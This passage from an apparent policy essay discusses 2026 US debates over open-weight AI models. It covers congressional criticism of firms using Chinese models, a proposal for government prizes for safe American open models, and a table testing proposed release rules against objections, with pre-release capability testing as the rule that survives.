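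In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race with China*, 2026). On 20 November two House committees criticized Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor for using Chinese models, and warned that removing such models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Twelve days later, the BSA urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasizing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Much of the autumn's dispute was therefore about cost and dependence on China, and taking a side in it did not require any particular view about pandemics.

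Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, payable only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He also suggests that closed laboratories sell open developers the right to train on the closed models' answers. The United States could then spread better safeguards around the world and would have more credibility in negotiating limits with China. The program could reduce the risk if the safeguards are hard to remove, but otherwise it would narrow the gap between closed models and those anyone can download.

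### Rules that the objections defeat

| Proposed rule | Objection it has to answer |
|---|---|
| Forbid all capable open-weight models | It gives up the benefits of models that add no catastrophic risk, and concentrates power |
| Forbid American companies to use Chinese open models | Attackers can still download them |
| Withhold any model with an imaginable catastrophic use | It would also have stopped encryption |
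| Cap the total yearly risk at a fixed number | Nobody can verify the number |
| Withhold a model if tests show that it makes a mass-casualty attack easier | It may buy only months, and may slow safety research |

The first four rules fail for the reasons given. The last rule survives the doubts about probabilities and the comparison with Pascal's mugger because it relies on evidence about a particular model and concerns a limited loss. Its supporters must still show that the months gained are worth more than the research and other benefits lost.

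People on several sides of the debate support the testing it requires. Amodei wants testing to be mandatory, and Greenblatt wants outside experts to scrutinize it. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions but consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. The four disagree about what a developer should have to do when a model fails the tests.
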